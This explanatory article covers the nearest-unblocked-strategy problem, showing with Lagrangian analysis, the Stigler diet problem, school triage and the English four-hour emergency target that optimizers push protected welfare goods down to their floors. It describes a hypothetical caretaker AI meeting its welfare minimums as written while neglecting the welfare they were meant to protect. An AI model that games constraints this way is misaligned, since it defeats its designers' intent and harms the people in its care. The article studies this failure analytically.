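# Nearest unblocked strategy when human welfare is protected by minimum thresholds

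## Floors on human welfare as limits on an optimizer

In AI safety, a nearest unblocked strategy is the plan an optimizing system turns to when a rule excludes the plan it would otherwise have chosen. The replacement is often very similar to the original. This problem can arise when a designer has a powerful system maximize one quantity on condition that people stay above some minimum level of health, knowledge, friendship or autonomy. A strong optimizer often gains nothing by giving people more than the minimum, and it can gain a good deal by finding an easy way to meet the minimum as written without providing the welfare it was meant to protect.

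### Plans, objectives and floors

An optimizer is anything that searches a set of possible plans and picks the one that scores highest on some quantity. Scheduling software does this, and so does a person with a spreadsheet. The quantity is the optimizer's objective. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, give the standard form of such a problem:

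maximize f(x), subject to g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0.

Here x is the plan, a list of numbers for the things the decision-maker controls. The objective f gives each plan a single score. The constraints are g and h, and there can be any number of them. The plans that satisfy every constraint form the feasible set, and the solution is the plan in that set with the highest f(x).

Many constraints, such as budgets, describe what is physically or financially possible. Laufer and colleagues use the term values-driven constraints for those a designer adds to guarantee some ethical or social baseline. A floor is a values-driven constraint that requires w(x) ≥ m, where the welfare criterion w(x) measures how people fare in some respect under plan x, and m is the minimum allowed. (In the standard form this becomes m − w(x) ≤ 0.) Several floors that a plan must meet all at once are conjunctive floors. Mathematically,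 a floor works like a budget, in that it only removes plans from the set. It doesn't reward a plan for exceeding m, so friendship scores of 10 and 90 both simply pass a floor of 10.

The criterion is also only a proxy for the good it is meant to protect. Someone who wants to protect knowledge has to choose something countable, perhaps years of schooling or a test score. The floor then applies to that number, even if people learn nothing.

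### Why maximize pleasure and put floors under the rest

What counts as faring well has long been disputed. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines well-being in the usual way, as what is intrinsically good for someone, unlike wealth, which is good only as a means to something else. In 1984 Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three types. His classification became standard, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive one.

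Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham thought a pleasure's value depended on its duration and intensity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* discusses the best-known objection, Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user a lifetime of convincing illusions, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. If only pleasure matters, plugging in could be the best thing a person ever does, but Nozick thought it would be a big mistake.

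Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true. Someone on the experience machine who wants to write a novel never writes it, so her desire goes unfulfilled. More careful versions of the theory are based on what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. John Rawls challenges these versions with the example of a brilliant, fully informed mathematician who wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is the best life for her.

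Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people beyond any pleasure or satisfied desire they bring. Some also include autonomy. Critics call the view elitist because it seems to imply that things can be good for people whether they like them or not. One reply is a hybrid theory on which the listed goods benefit people only when they also enjoy or want them.

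Nobody has settled which theory of welfare is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the experience machine leaves hedonists and their opponents in a stand-off, and philosophers who cite it briefly to dismiss hedonism are too hasty. A designer who is unsure might choose pleasure as the objective because it matters to some extent on every theory. Hedonists think it is all that matters, an objective list can include it, and most people want it. But if hedonism is false, an unrestricted pleasure maximizer could do something dreadful, such as putting everybody on the machine. Floors on knowledge, friendship and autonomy rule that out, provided the criteria track real knowledge and real friends rather than the experience of having them.

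Floors also let a designer specify that nobody should be without friends, even if the designer can't say how much pleasure a friendship is worth. T. M. Scanlon doubted that any theory would ever explain how the different elements of a good life compare, because so much depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people make such comparisons all the time, for example when someone considers a well-paid job many miles from friends and family. That may be true, but considering one job offer is very different from writing down an exchange rate for a machine to apply to everyone.

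This hedge favors hedonism, because all effort beyond the minimums goes toward what hedonists count as good. No floor protects satisfied desires as such, though the floor on autonomy comes closest.

### The caretaker with 100 units

In a simple hypothetical case, a caretaker AI looks after a group of people, treated here as one person. It has 100 units of resources to divide among pleasure, knowledge, friendship, autonomy, health and play. Each unit spent on a good produces one unit of that good, and for now the caretaker measures every good correctly. Its objective is to maximize pleasure while keeping knowledge, friendship, autonomy and health at or above a floor of 10 units each. Play also matters to the people, but nobody listed it, so it has no floor and isn't part of the objective.

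A plan that spends 20 units on pleasure and 16 on each of the other five goods is feasible. A second plan spends 50 on pleasure, 15 each on knowledge and health, 10 on autonomy, and 5 each on friendship and play. It fails because 5 is below the minimum for friendship, and the extra pleasure doesn't make up for that. A third plan, which moves all 16 units of play in the first plan to pleasure, passes even though it includes no play.

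The caretaker's designers left out play through carelessness, which is an easy mistake to make. A critic can show that a list of goods is unsatisfactory by naming one more thing that makes people better off, and the only method for compiling the list, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is reflective judgement. Laufer and colleagues distinguish careless omissions from deliberate ones. In their example, a shirt company that minimizes the cost of its textiles switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The model's designer may or may not have known about the conditions, and nobody can tell which by looking at the model.

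### Weighted sums and satisficing

The obvious alternative to a floor is to put all the goods into the objective and give each a weight. Suppose a unit of pleasure counts for 3 and a unit of friendship for 2. Moving one unit of resources from friendship to pleasure then gains 3 and loses 2, so it raises the total whether friendship stands at 16 or at 1. A designer can make each further unit of pleasure count for less, but a large enough gain elsewhere will usually still outweigh the lost friendship. A floor of 10 on friendship blocks the trade when friendship is at 10 or below, however large the gain.

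Above 10, a floor protects friendship less than a weighted sum does. A weighted sum always counts a little more friendship as a little better, whereas with a floor 10 and 60 count as equally good. The optimizer can't let friendship fall below 10 for any gain elsewhere, but it will give up everything above 10 for even the smallest gain.

An old thought experiment shows why people want firmer protection for human welfare than a sum provides. A soul waiting to be born may choose between eighty years of a very fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels some faint pleasure and can live as long as the soul likes. If value is just the intensity of pleasure added up over time, a long enough oyster life must be better, yet many people say they would refuse it at any length. J. S. Mill held that pleasures like reading Shakespeare are worth more than any amount of the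 lower kind. This priority is stronger than a floor, because Mill's higher pleasures keep it however much of them a person already has, while friendship in the caretaker's world has priority only for its first 10 units.

People also confuse floors with satisficing. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) traces that notion to Herbert Simon, who in 1955 described an agent that looks for an option meeting some aspiration level instead of optimizing. *Satisficing Behavior* gives the stock example of a shopper who decides in advance what would be good enough and buys the first product that qualifies. A satisficing agent has a threshold on its objective and stops searching once an option meets it. When the thresholds are floors on other quantities, the agent keeps searching for more of its objective. A caretaker that satisficed on pleasure at 20 could stop at the first plan above,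 which has 16 units for everything else. The caretaker with floors rejects that plan because others offer more pleasure.

According to Artinger and colleagues, satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when the probabilities are known, but can be highly effective when they are not. Whether it would make an AI safer is a separate question.

### Side constraints and goals

The idea of limiting how a goal is pursued, rather than adding another goal, has a history in moral philosophy, and the usual reference is Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The book opens with the claim that individuals have rights and that there are things nobody may do to them. Treating these rights as a goal would mean trying to bring about as few violations as possible, which Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights". He instead treated rights as "side constraints upon the actions to be done" (quoted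 in a University at Buffalo course module).

A constraint against killing and a goal of minimizing killings conflict when one killing would prevent several. Suppose W is about to kill three people, and A can stop W only by killing B, who has done nothing. If the goal is to minimize killings, A should kill B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that Nozick held A may not, even though more people die. A does not face a dilemma, because Nozick's constraint forbids killing but does not require anyone to prevent other people from killing, as course notes from Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* point out.

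A welfare floor resembles a side constraint in that no gain in the objective, however large, permits breaking it. Unlike a ban on an action, it applies to how people end up, whatever the cause. If an epidemic drags health down to 4, a caretaker ordered only to do no harm breaks no rule by doing nothing, but a caretaker with a health floor of 10 has to act. Nozick's rights are negative, which means, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that they specify conduct that "may not be done to individuals" rather than conduct that others owe them.

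Floors can therefore be impossible to meet. Ten floors of 11 units each require 110 units, so a caretaker with 100 cannot meet them all. By contrast, an agent can normally obey any number of bans on killing and assault by doing nothing.

Floors also permit things that Nozick's constraints would not. The caretaker can cut someone's friendship score from 40 to 10 purely for another person's pleasure without breaching a floor, yet Nozick objected to using one person for the benefit of others. Cutting it for the person's own pleasure raises a different worry, because Nozick saw that an argument against sacrificing one person for another does not rule out forcing a benefit on somebody. Ruling that out requires a right that protects a person's choices even when they leave her worse off. An autonomy floor of 10 does not provide that right, since the caretaker can overrule her repeatedly as long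 as her autonomy score does not fall below 10.

How absolute a constraint should be is also an open question. Nozick left room for an exception to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that he moves illicitly from "to some extent" to "entirely". A floor written as an inequality applies even in emergencies unless someone adds an exception.

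### The bare minimum

Laufer and colleagues argue that constraints can be a weak way to achieve ethical goals. Their toy example is a man who gives up all food with added sugar. He may want to lose weight, snack less or protest against the sugar industry, but the rule is the same in each case. It doesn't help him choose among foods without added sugar, so if he wants to lose weight, he can follow it perfectly and still not lose any.

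A housing developer is a closer analogy to the caretaker. The developer wants profit, but the law requires a new tower to contain a minimum number of rent-stabilized flats. If the developer would have built that many anyway, the constraint is trivial, meaning it leaves the best plan unchanged. Otherwise, the most profitable plan may well contain the minimum number and no more. The authors write that solutions tend to "bump up against" constraints.

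Swapping the objective and the constraint can greatly change the outcome. A city may hire private bus companies that maximize profit while guaranteeing low-income neighbourhoods some level of access, or it may run a public agency that maximizes access within a budget. Both designs involve access and cost, but Laufer and colleagues expect them to lead to vastly different levels of access.

They do not conclude that every value belongs in the objective. Safety, for example, may work better as a constraint on a car's design, because a car designed only for safety would never be driven. The flats and the buses are illustrations, without data on what any developer built or how often any bus ran. The claim about the bare minimum describes what tends to happen, and they do not state the conditions under which it must happen.

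## Why the optimum lies exactly at the floor

The caretaker with 100 units has exactly one best plan, which is to spend 10 units each on knowledge, friendship, autonomy and health, nothing on play, and the remaining 60 on pleasure.

Suppose a plan gives friendship 16 units. The caretaker can improve it by moving 6 of them to pleasure, because friendship still meets its floor of 10 and the other goods stay the same. So the original plan can't be the best one, and neither can any other plan that gives friendship more than 10 units, even 10.1. Knowledge, autonomy and health end up exactly at their floors for the same reason. Play has no floor, so it falls to zero.

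A floor is binding when lowering it would let the objective rise, and slack when the best plan lies above it. All four floors here are binding. For example, pleasure would rise to 61 if the designers lowered the friendship floor to 9, and fall to 59 if they raised it to 11. A floor's shadow price is the amount the objective falls when the floor rises by one unit, which here is 1 for each floor. A plan that meets a floor exactly is called boundary-hugging.

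The shadow price depends on how many resources a good takes to provide. If each unit of friendship took 3 units of resources, meeting the friendship floor would take 30 units, pleasure would drop to 40, and an eleventh unit of friendship would reduce pleasure by another 3 units. The caretaker would still provide exactly 10 units of friendship.

Designers can get more friendship by raising its floor. If each unit of every good again takes one unit of resources, raising all four floors from 20 to 25 uses up the 20 units that would otherwise go to pleasure.

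### The Lagrangian

The standard tool for larger problems is the Lagrangian, which puts a price on each constraint and adds everything up in a single expression. Write p for pleasure, k for knowledge, r for friendship, a for autonomy, h for health and y for play. The caretaker's Lagrangian is

L = p + λ(100 − p − k − r − a − h − y) + μ₁(k − 10) + μ₂(r − 10) + μ₃(a − 10) + μ₄(h − 10) + νy.

The first term, p, is the objective. The next bracket is the amount of unspent resources, and λ is the value of one more unit of resources, measured in pleasure. Each μ is the shadow price of a floor, and the bracket after it is the amount by which the good exceeds that floor. The last term treats the constraint that play can't go below zero in the same way. None of these prices can be negative, because loosening a constraint never makes the best plan worse.

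At the best plan, a tiny change in any one quantity leaves L the same. For pleasure this means 1 − λ = 0, so λ = 1. For friendship it means −λ + μ₂ = 0, so μ₂ = 1. The same method gives ν and the multipliers for the other three floors.

The best plan also satisfies a condition called complementary slackness, which for friendship is

μ₂(r − 10) = 0.

At the optimum, a floor's multiplier can be positive only if the good is exactly at its floor. The multiplier on r's floor, μ₂, is 1, so r must be 10. The same condition puts the other protected goods at 10 and play at 0. The budget's multiplier, λ, is also positive, so the caretaker spends the whole budget, which leaves 60 for pleasure.

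The reasoning extends to cases where a good is partly useful to the objective. Suppose one more unit of good i costs cᵢ units of resources and adds fᵢ to the objective. If the best plan includes any of good i beyond what is physically unavoidable, then

fᵢ + μᵢ = λcᵢ.

The right-hand side is how much the same resources would add to the objective if used elsewhere. If the good adds nothing to the objective, then μᵢ = λcᵢ. This is positive whenever the good uses resources that could increase the objective, so the good ends up exactly at its floor.

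The optimum stays at the floor even if the protected good contributes a little to the objective. Suppose each unit of friendship brings half a unit of pleasure. The shadow price of the friendship floor falls from 1 to 0.5, but the caretaker still stops at 10, because a unit of resources spent directly on pleasure brings twice as much. A good rises above its floor only if it adds as much to the objective as the best alternative use of the same resources.

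These equations assume that quantities can vary smoothly. If friendship came only in blocks of 4 units, the caretaker would provide 12 units, the smallest available amount that meets the floor.

### Goods the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result that doesn't assume prices or a linear objective. In their model, a state s lists the levels of several attributes of the world, and a human's utility rises with each of them. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so raising any attribute uses up more of what is available. Each attribute sᵢ also has a lower bound bᵢ.

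The human can change the world only through a robot, meaning any AI agent. The robot's objective, called a proxy utility function, is continuous and increases with the attributes it includes, but it omits at least one attribute the human cares about. Starting from some initial state, the robot moves through possible states, raising the proxy's value step by step until it reaches its maximum.

Their Theorem 1 concerns robots that settle on a final state s*. In that state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lower bound. The proof is the same exchange that moved 6 units from friendship to pleasure:

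1. Suppose some unmentioned attribute k is above its lower bound in the final state.
2. Lower it by a small amount ε, still staying above the bound. Because C is strictly increasing, C falls, which frees some resources.
3. Raise some mentioned attribute j by a small amount δ. Because C is continuous, a small enough δ keeps the new state possible.
4. The proxy rises with j and doesn't depend on k, so the new state scores higher.
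5. The final state was therefore not the best one for the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that the robot gets the proxy as high as it can go.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsurprising and note that the final state may even be optimal. For example, the lower bounds could be high enough for a decent life. They need a separate theorem, with further conditions, to show when the human's losses can grow without limit.

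The paper doesn't discuss floors that a designer adds, but the same proof covers them. Suppose the designer requires an unmentioned attribute sₖ to be at least mₖ, where mₖ is higher than the attribute's existing lower bound bₖ. The robot now chooses only among states that meet this requirement, which is the original problem with a higher lower bound. The proof doesn't depend on where a bound comes from, so if the robot settles, the attribute ends up at mₖ.

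A floor on a good outside the objective therefore only raises the level to which the optimizer drives that good. Friendship ends at its floor of 10 for the same reason that play ends at 0. The starting point doesn't matter, so someone who began with a friendship score of 40 also ends up with 10.

Raising that level can still do a lot of good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommendation system whose designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designer includes only ad revenue and engagement quality in the objective, since community well-being is extremely hard to measure. In their simulation, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly.

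In this example, the best state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. If the system maximizes revenue plus engagement quality, and the other two attributes can't go below zero, it sets diversity and community well-being to 0 and the other two to about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1. With floors of 3 on diversity and well-being, both end up at exactly 3, but the total rises to 18.8. Because of the squares, the first few units of diversity reduce revenue very little. Floors of 5 bring the total to 20, and floors of 7 lower it to 16 because they reduce revenue and engagement too much. So floors can work very well, even though the optimizer stays right at them, if the designer knows roughly where to set them.

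### When health stays above its floor

Theorem 1 doesn't cover goods that help produce what the optimizer is maximizing. Suppose the caretaker can't buy pleasure directly, only stimulation such as music and good food. Pleasure is stimulation multiplied by health, because a sick person enjoys a concert less than a healthy one does.

The floors on knowledge, friendship and autonomy still take 30 units, and play still gets nothing. That leaves 70 units for stimulation and health. Keeping health at its floor of 10 would leave 60 for stimulation and give 60 × 10 = 600 units of pleasure. Splitting the 70 evenly gives 35 × 35 = 1,225, the largest product of any two numbers that add up to 70. So the caretaker spends 35 units on health, three and a half times the minimum.

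The health floor is now slack and its shadow price is zero. The designers could delete it, or raise it as high as 35, without changing the plan. If they raised it to 40, the caretaker would spend 40 on health and 30 on stimulation, and pleasure would fall by 25 to 1,200. The other three floors still bind. Raising one of them by a unit lowers pleasure by about 35 units, because that unit would otherwise have gone to health or stimulation.

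Health is high here only because it is the best available way to produce pleasure. Suppose somebody invents a device that produces 21 units of pleasure per unit of resources, however sick its user is. The best plan is now to spend 60 units on the device and 10 on health, which gives 1,260 units of pleasure instead of 1,225. Health drops from 35 to 10, although the floor and the objective are unchanged. Designers who remove a floor because it has never made a difference are assuming that no such device will be invented.

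### Margins under uncertainty

So far, the caretaker has known exactly what each plan would deliver. Suppose instead that spending x units on friendship delivers a normally distributed amount with a mean of x and a standard deviation of 2. A plan to deliver exactly 10 would then fall below the floor of 10 half the time.

If the designers require a 95 percent chance of meeting each floor, the caretaker has to aim above it. On a bell curve, 95 percent of results lie above the point 1.645 standard deviations below the average, so the plan must provide 10 + 1.645 × 2, or about 13.3 units. If all four protected goods are equally unpredictable, they take about 53 units together, which leaves 47 for pleasure instead of 60. If the designers instead require a 95 percent chance of meeting all four floors at once, and the errors are independent, each floor needs a 98.7 percent chance. That takes about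 14.5 units per good and leaves 42 for pleasure.

People in this world get more than the minimum on average, but the extra units are there only to prevent a breach. The optimizer still plans for the lowest level allowed, which has moved from 10 to 13.3. If better forecasting cuts the standard deviation from 2 to 0.5, the planned level of friendship falls from 13.3 to 10.8. Checking on people during the year and topping them up when they run low would have a similar effect. A more capable optimizer therefore tends to leave people a smaller margin.

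The size of the margin also depends on how the designers word the requirement. If the floor applies to average friendship, the caretaker needs no margin and can leave people below 10 half the time. No margin can guarantee the floor without exception if the error follows a bell curve, because a bell curve has no lowest value. If the error can never exceed 3 units, a plan of 13 guarantees the floor.

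### The cheapest adequate diet

A real optimization problem with floors on human needs was solved exactly in 1947. The economist George Stigler had posed it two years earlier in an article on the cost of subsistence, where he looked for the cheapest diet, chosen from 77 foods, that would meet a person's minimum needs for nine nutrients. *Stigler's Diet Problem Revisited* (Garille and Gass, 2001) describes the person as a man weighing 154 pounds. Minimizing cost is the same as maximizing the money left over, so the nutrients correspond to friendship and health, and the money left over corresponds to pleasure.

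Stigler knew of no method for solving such a problem exactly, but by clever trial and error he found a diet costing $39.93 a year in 1939 prices. Dantzig (1990) recalls in *The Diet Problem* that Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards used Stigler's data to test the simplex method. Dantzig had just invented this method for solving linear programs, which are optimization problems whose objective and constraints are all linear. Nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 man-days to find the optimum, $39.69, which was only 24 cents less than the cost of Stigler's diet.

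*Stigler's diet problem* (Gass and Harris, 2001) lists the diet's five foods as wheat flour, cabbage, spinach, beef liver and dried navy beans. Stigler's own version had evaporated milk instead of liver. The other 72 foods, including eggs, cheese, fresh milk and every fruit, dropped out.

Google's programming tutorial *The Stigler Diet Problem* solves the problem again and gets the same five foods at a cost of $39.66, three cents below the historical figure. Navy beans ($22.28) and flour ($10.77) make up five sixths of the cost. The tutorial gives the amount of each nutrient in the diet but no shadow prices. These are the nutrient prices at which each of the five foods is worth exactly what it costs, and they can be calculated from the tutorial's food data. The last column of the table uses them to show how much the cost of a year's food would rise if one minimum increased by 1 percent.

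| Nutrient | Daily minimum | Daily amount in the diet | Yearly cost of a 1 percent higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories | 3,000 | 3,000 | 9.6 cents |
| Protein | 70 g | 147 g | 0 |
| Calcium | 0.8 g | 0.8 g | 9.3 cents |
| Iron | 12 mg | 60 mg | 0 |
| Vitamin A | 5,000 IU | 5,000 IU | 0.7 cents |
| Thiamine | 1.8 mg | 4.1 mg | 0 |
| Riboflavin | 2.7 mg | 2.7 mg | 16.1 cents |
| Niacin | 18 mg | 27 mg | 0 |
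| Vitamin C | 75 mg | 75 mg | 3.9 cents |

Five of the nine nutrients are exactly at their minimum, and these are the five with a positive shadow price, as complementary slackness requires. Riboflavin's minimum is the most expensive to raise. Protein, iron, thiamine and niacin exceed their minimums.

The diet exceeds some nutrient minimums as a by-product of meeting others cheaply. It includes so many beans because they are a cheap source of calories and supply 87 percent of the calcium. The beans alone also provide about 103 grams of protein and 48 milligrams of iron a day, well above both minimums. The eater gets five times the required iron because the beans contain it, and would lose the surplus if somebody sold equally cheap beans without iron.

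There are five foods for five binding floors because hitting five targets exactly generally takes five adjustable quantities, and a sixth food is worth buying only if it ties with the others on value for money. Adding floors therefore adds variety slowly. *The Diet Problem Revisited* (Bassi, 1976) updated the problem to 1975 with 16 requirements. Seven foods met them all, and seven of the requirements were met at exactly 100 percent. The nutrient furthest above its requirement was vitamin B12, at 308 percent. In a teaching exercise by Wallingford and Masters (2025), diets with only lower bounds on a few nutrients also consisted of a few foods in extreme quantities. The diets became more varied with both upper and lower bounds on more nutrients.

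The diet has no margin for error either. Dantzig describes a passage in which Stigler asks what counts as an apple, since the vitamin C in 100 grams can vary from 2.0 to 20.8 units depending on the variety, and also depends on storage and cooking. The optimizer treats the figure for each food as exact. A man living on the computed diet would fall short of 75 milligrams of vitamin C whenever his cabbage contained slightly less of it than the table lists.

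Stigler posed the problem as a mathematical exercise and didn't suggest that anyone eat this way. Taste and variety appear in neither the objective nor the floors, like play in the caretaker's world. According to Dantzig, Stigler remarked in a footnote that the low-cost diets recommended by officials cost twice as much as his. Some of the extra money presumably went on making the food bearable. Dantzig later tried to live on a computed diet and had a different kind of trouble with goods and harms that his constraints left out.

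The diet problem is good evidence that optima tend to lie on constraint boundaries, because its data are real and its solution is exact. However, it is a small linear problem, and its nutrient figures directly measure the quantities being constrained, whereas friendship and autonomy are much harder to measure.

### Floors under total welfare

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) apply the same mathematics to floors on individual people's welfare. They study how to align one AI model with many people who disagree about how it should behave. They measure a person's welfare by how much better the model's choices are for that person than random choices between two options, so someone with negative welfare would be better off with a coin toss.

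The objective is total welfare, with a weight wₙ for each person n. A floor then requires that person's welfare Uₙ to be at least bₙ. Their Theorem 4 covers any set of linear constraints that some model can satisfy. Applied to floors, it shows that the best model under the constraints also maximizes a sum without constraints,

Σ (wₙ + ηₙ)Uₙ, where ηₙ ≥ 0 and ηₙ(Uₙ − bₙ) = 0.

The multiplier ηₙ plays the same role as μ in the caretaker's Lagrangian. It is zero for anyone above their floor, and it gives anyone who would otherwise fall below their floor just enough extra weight to hold them there. The theorem also shows that raising the floors never increases total welfare, and that each further increase reduces it by at least as much as the one before. Likewise, raising the health floor to 35 in the stimulation example leaves the achievable maximum unchanged, and raising it further lowers that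 maximum by progressively more.

The designer has to choose the floors. A floor of zero guarantees that nobody does worse than under random choice. The highest floor that everyone can have at once is the most welfare that any model gives its worst-off person. Above that level, no model satisfies the constraints.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on the Community Alignment dataset, in which people choose between responses from language models. They fitted a preference model to each of 2,387 annotators' choices and computed the welfare each annotator would get under different ways of combining the models. Maximizing total welfare without floors left some annotators with negative welfare. Adding floors kept everyone at or above the minimum. Tighter floors were binding for more people and narrowed the spread of welfare, mainly by raising the welfare of people who had been badly harmed. Floors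 also lowered average welfare, and tighter floors lowered it further. A small number of binding floors accounted for this drop.

Boundary-hugging is far less harmful here than in the caretaker's world, because the objective is total welfare itself. The welfare of everyone with a positive weight counts toward the objective even above their floor, so the optimizer holds someone at the floor only when doing more for them would take too much from others. Whatever it takes from one person raises another person's welfare, whereas whatever the caretaker takes from friendship goes to pleasure alone.

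The guarantees apply only to the annotators' fitted preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues described the responses with 15 features and don't claim that 15 would be enough in practice. If the features omit something a person cares about, the floor doesn't protect it, and the person's actual welfare can fall below the intended minimum while their computed welfare stays above it.

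## How schools, hospitals and trained agents behave at thresholds

A perfectly informed optimizer stops exactly at its floors. Teachers, doctors and officials know far less and have motives besides their assigned goal, so they might behave differently. Researchers have studied how these workers respond to thresholds on test scores, waiting times and incomes.

Thresholds in schools and hospitals are usually used to count people. Officials may judge a school by how many pupils pass a test, or a hospital by the share of patients it deals with in time. The caretaker AI, by contrast, had to bring everyone up to 10, so a person at 3 would get 7 more units. An organization that earns credit for each person who reaches 10 gets none for raising someone from 3 to 9, but full credit for raising someone from 9 to 10. It therefore has a reason to concentrate on people just below the threshold and neglect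 everyone else, including the worst off.

### Pupils just below the pass mark

The No Child Left Behind Act held American schools accountable for how many pupils scored "proficient" on state tests. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) examines what happened in the Chicago Public Schools after the law took effect in 2002, and after the district introduced similar reforms in 1996.

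Both reforms raised reading and math scores among pupils in the middle of the achievement range. The least academically advantaged pupils did not gain, and Neal and Schanzenbach found only mixed evidence of gains among the most advantaged. That is roughly what one would expect if teachers concentrated on pupils near the pass mark.

The pass mark was harder to reach in some grades and years than in others. The results for fifth graders, and for sixth graders after the 1996 reform, suggest that the choice of pass mark determines how much time teachers devote to pupils of different abilities. This is inferred from test scores, which show that the weakest pupils missed out on the gains but not that the reforms harmed them.

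More direct evidence of what teachers do comes from *Below the bubble* (Booher-Jennings, 2005), a study of an urban elementary school in Texas. It found that teachers practised "educational triage" to make scores appear to be improving. They diverted resources to "bubble kids", the pupils they believed were on the threshold of passing the state test.

A newspaper column about the study, *TAKS push not so equal*, quotes teachers explaining the reasoning. One says of a third grader scoring 22 that "even if they improve to a 40, they won't be close". But a pupil with a 60 is "in shooting range". Going from 22 to 40 would mean learning a great deal, but it wouldn't raise the number who passed.

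Booher-Jennings visited only one school, so her study can't show how common triage was. The columnist reports talking to dozens of teachers who did some version of it, which is suggestive but isn't a survey. The Chicago study covers a whole district, and its results fit the same explanation.

### Whom a planner lifts out of poverty first

Economists have worked out how an official with a fixed budget would best spend it if success is judged by a poverty statistic. The simplest such statistic is the headcount, the number or share of people below the poverty line. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, gives an example in which four people fall below a line of $1,100. The planner spends $100 to lift a person with an income of $1,000 to the line, and $300 to lift a person with $800. The remaining $600 isn't enough to lift either of the other two to the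 line. Spending it on them wouldn't change the headcount, so the planner has no incentive to spend it.

Planners who use other statistics choose very different plans. Suppose the remaining two people have $400 and $200, and the whole budget is $1,000. A planner who minimizes the sum of everyone's squared shortfalls starts with the poorest, because squaring makes large shortfalls count for much more than small ones. This planner gives $600 to the person with $200 and $400 to the person with $400. Three people now have $800 and one has $1,000. All four are still poor by the official definition, so the headcount hasn't changed, although the two poorest are much better off.

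In *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, Bourguignon and Fields (1990) studied this problem for the usual measures of poverty. They found that it's generally best to give the whole budget either to the poorest or to the richest of the poor. The exception is Amartya Sen's index, for which a combination is sometimes best. They explain that poverty measures had come to treat poverty as worse when more people were poor, when their average shortfall was larger, and when income was distributed more unequally among them. A headcount captures only the first of these.

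A statistic that includes the depth of poverty can still reward moving people just over the poverty line. *Discontinuous losses from poverty, generalized P-alpha measures, and optimal transfers* (Bourguignon and Fields, 1997) examines measures on which poverty drops suddenly when somebody crosses the line. Under such measures, the best plan may help the richest of the poor, the poorest, or both.

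Both can happen with the four people above. Suppose the planner minimizes the sum of squared shortfalls plus a penalty of 100,000 for each person below the line. The best plan spends $100 to lift the person who has $1,000 over the line and divides the other $900 between the two poorest, bringing each to $750. The person with $800 gets nothing, because they are too far below the line to lift over it cheaply and not poor enough to take priority.

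These results show that a planner can abandon the poorest without ill will or incompetence, because doing so is the optimal way to reduce the number of people below the poverty line. They are theorems and arithmetic about an ideal planner, so they don't show what real anti-poverty programs do.

A floor under every person's income would forbid helping only those nearest the line, but lifting all four people to $1,100 costs $2,000 and the planner has $1,000. When a floor is out of reach, somebody has to decide how to measure partial success. The number of people who meet the floor is an easy measure to choose, but the planner would maximize it by again helping those nearest the line.

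### The four-hour limit in English emergency departments

The best evidence that a crude threshold can do good comes from English hospitals. Since 2004, public hospitals with emergency departments have had to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The required share was 98 percent at first and fell to 95 percent in November 2010. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who stayed past four hours. The average payment for treating an emergency patient was $140. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. Computer systems tracked every patient's wait and alerted doctors as the limit approached.

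Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, analyzed 24.7 million visits by 14.7 million patients to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval after arrival and found a very large spike just before four hours. Data from a major American hospital has no such spike.

Staff could have produced the spike by recording false times. Gruber and colleagues tested for this by checking the last digit of each recorded wait, since honest records should end in each digit about equally often. They estimated that staff had miscoded less than 1 percent of records. Also, 23 percent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12. If falsifying times had been the main response, those hospitals could have falsified a few more and avoided the fines.

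#### How much waiting fell

Hospitals had no systematic waiting-time data from before the target, and it applied to all of them at once, so there was no untreated group for comparison. Gruber and colleagues therefore estimated what the graph would have looked like without the target. They fitted a smooth curve to the departures before 180 minutes and after 400 minutes, then used it to fill in the part between. They chose 180 by eye, and chose 400 so that the surplus of departures before four hours matched the shortage after.

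By this estimate, the target cut the average wait by 7 minutes across all patients and by 21 minutes for those in the affected range. Patients who left within four hours only because of the target waited 59 minutes less on average.

The target also raised by 4.6 percentage points, or 12 percent, the chance that a patient in the hour before the limit was admitted to hospital. But time spent in hospital and the number of procedures did not increase significantly, which suggests that many of the extra admissions were placeholders made to meet the target. The government still paid hospitals for each one, and total costs over 30 days rose by about 5 percent.

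#### How many lives it saved

Despite these distortions, deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 percent, among the patients whom the target affected. After a year the reduction was 3.1 percent. Gruber and colleagues estimate that 17,800 patients survived at least 30 days in 2012/13 because of the target. It cost about $43,000 per year of life saved, assuming the benefit lasts only a year and no further costs follow. The 2023 version of their paper, published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*, gives the same figures of 21 minutes and 14 percent.

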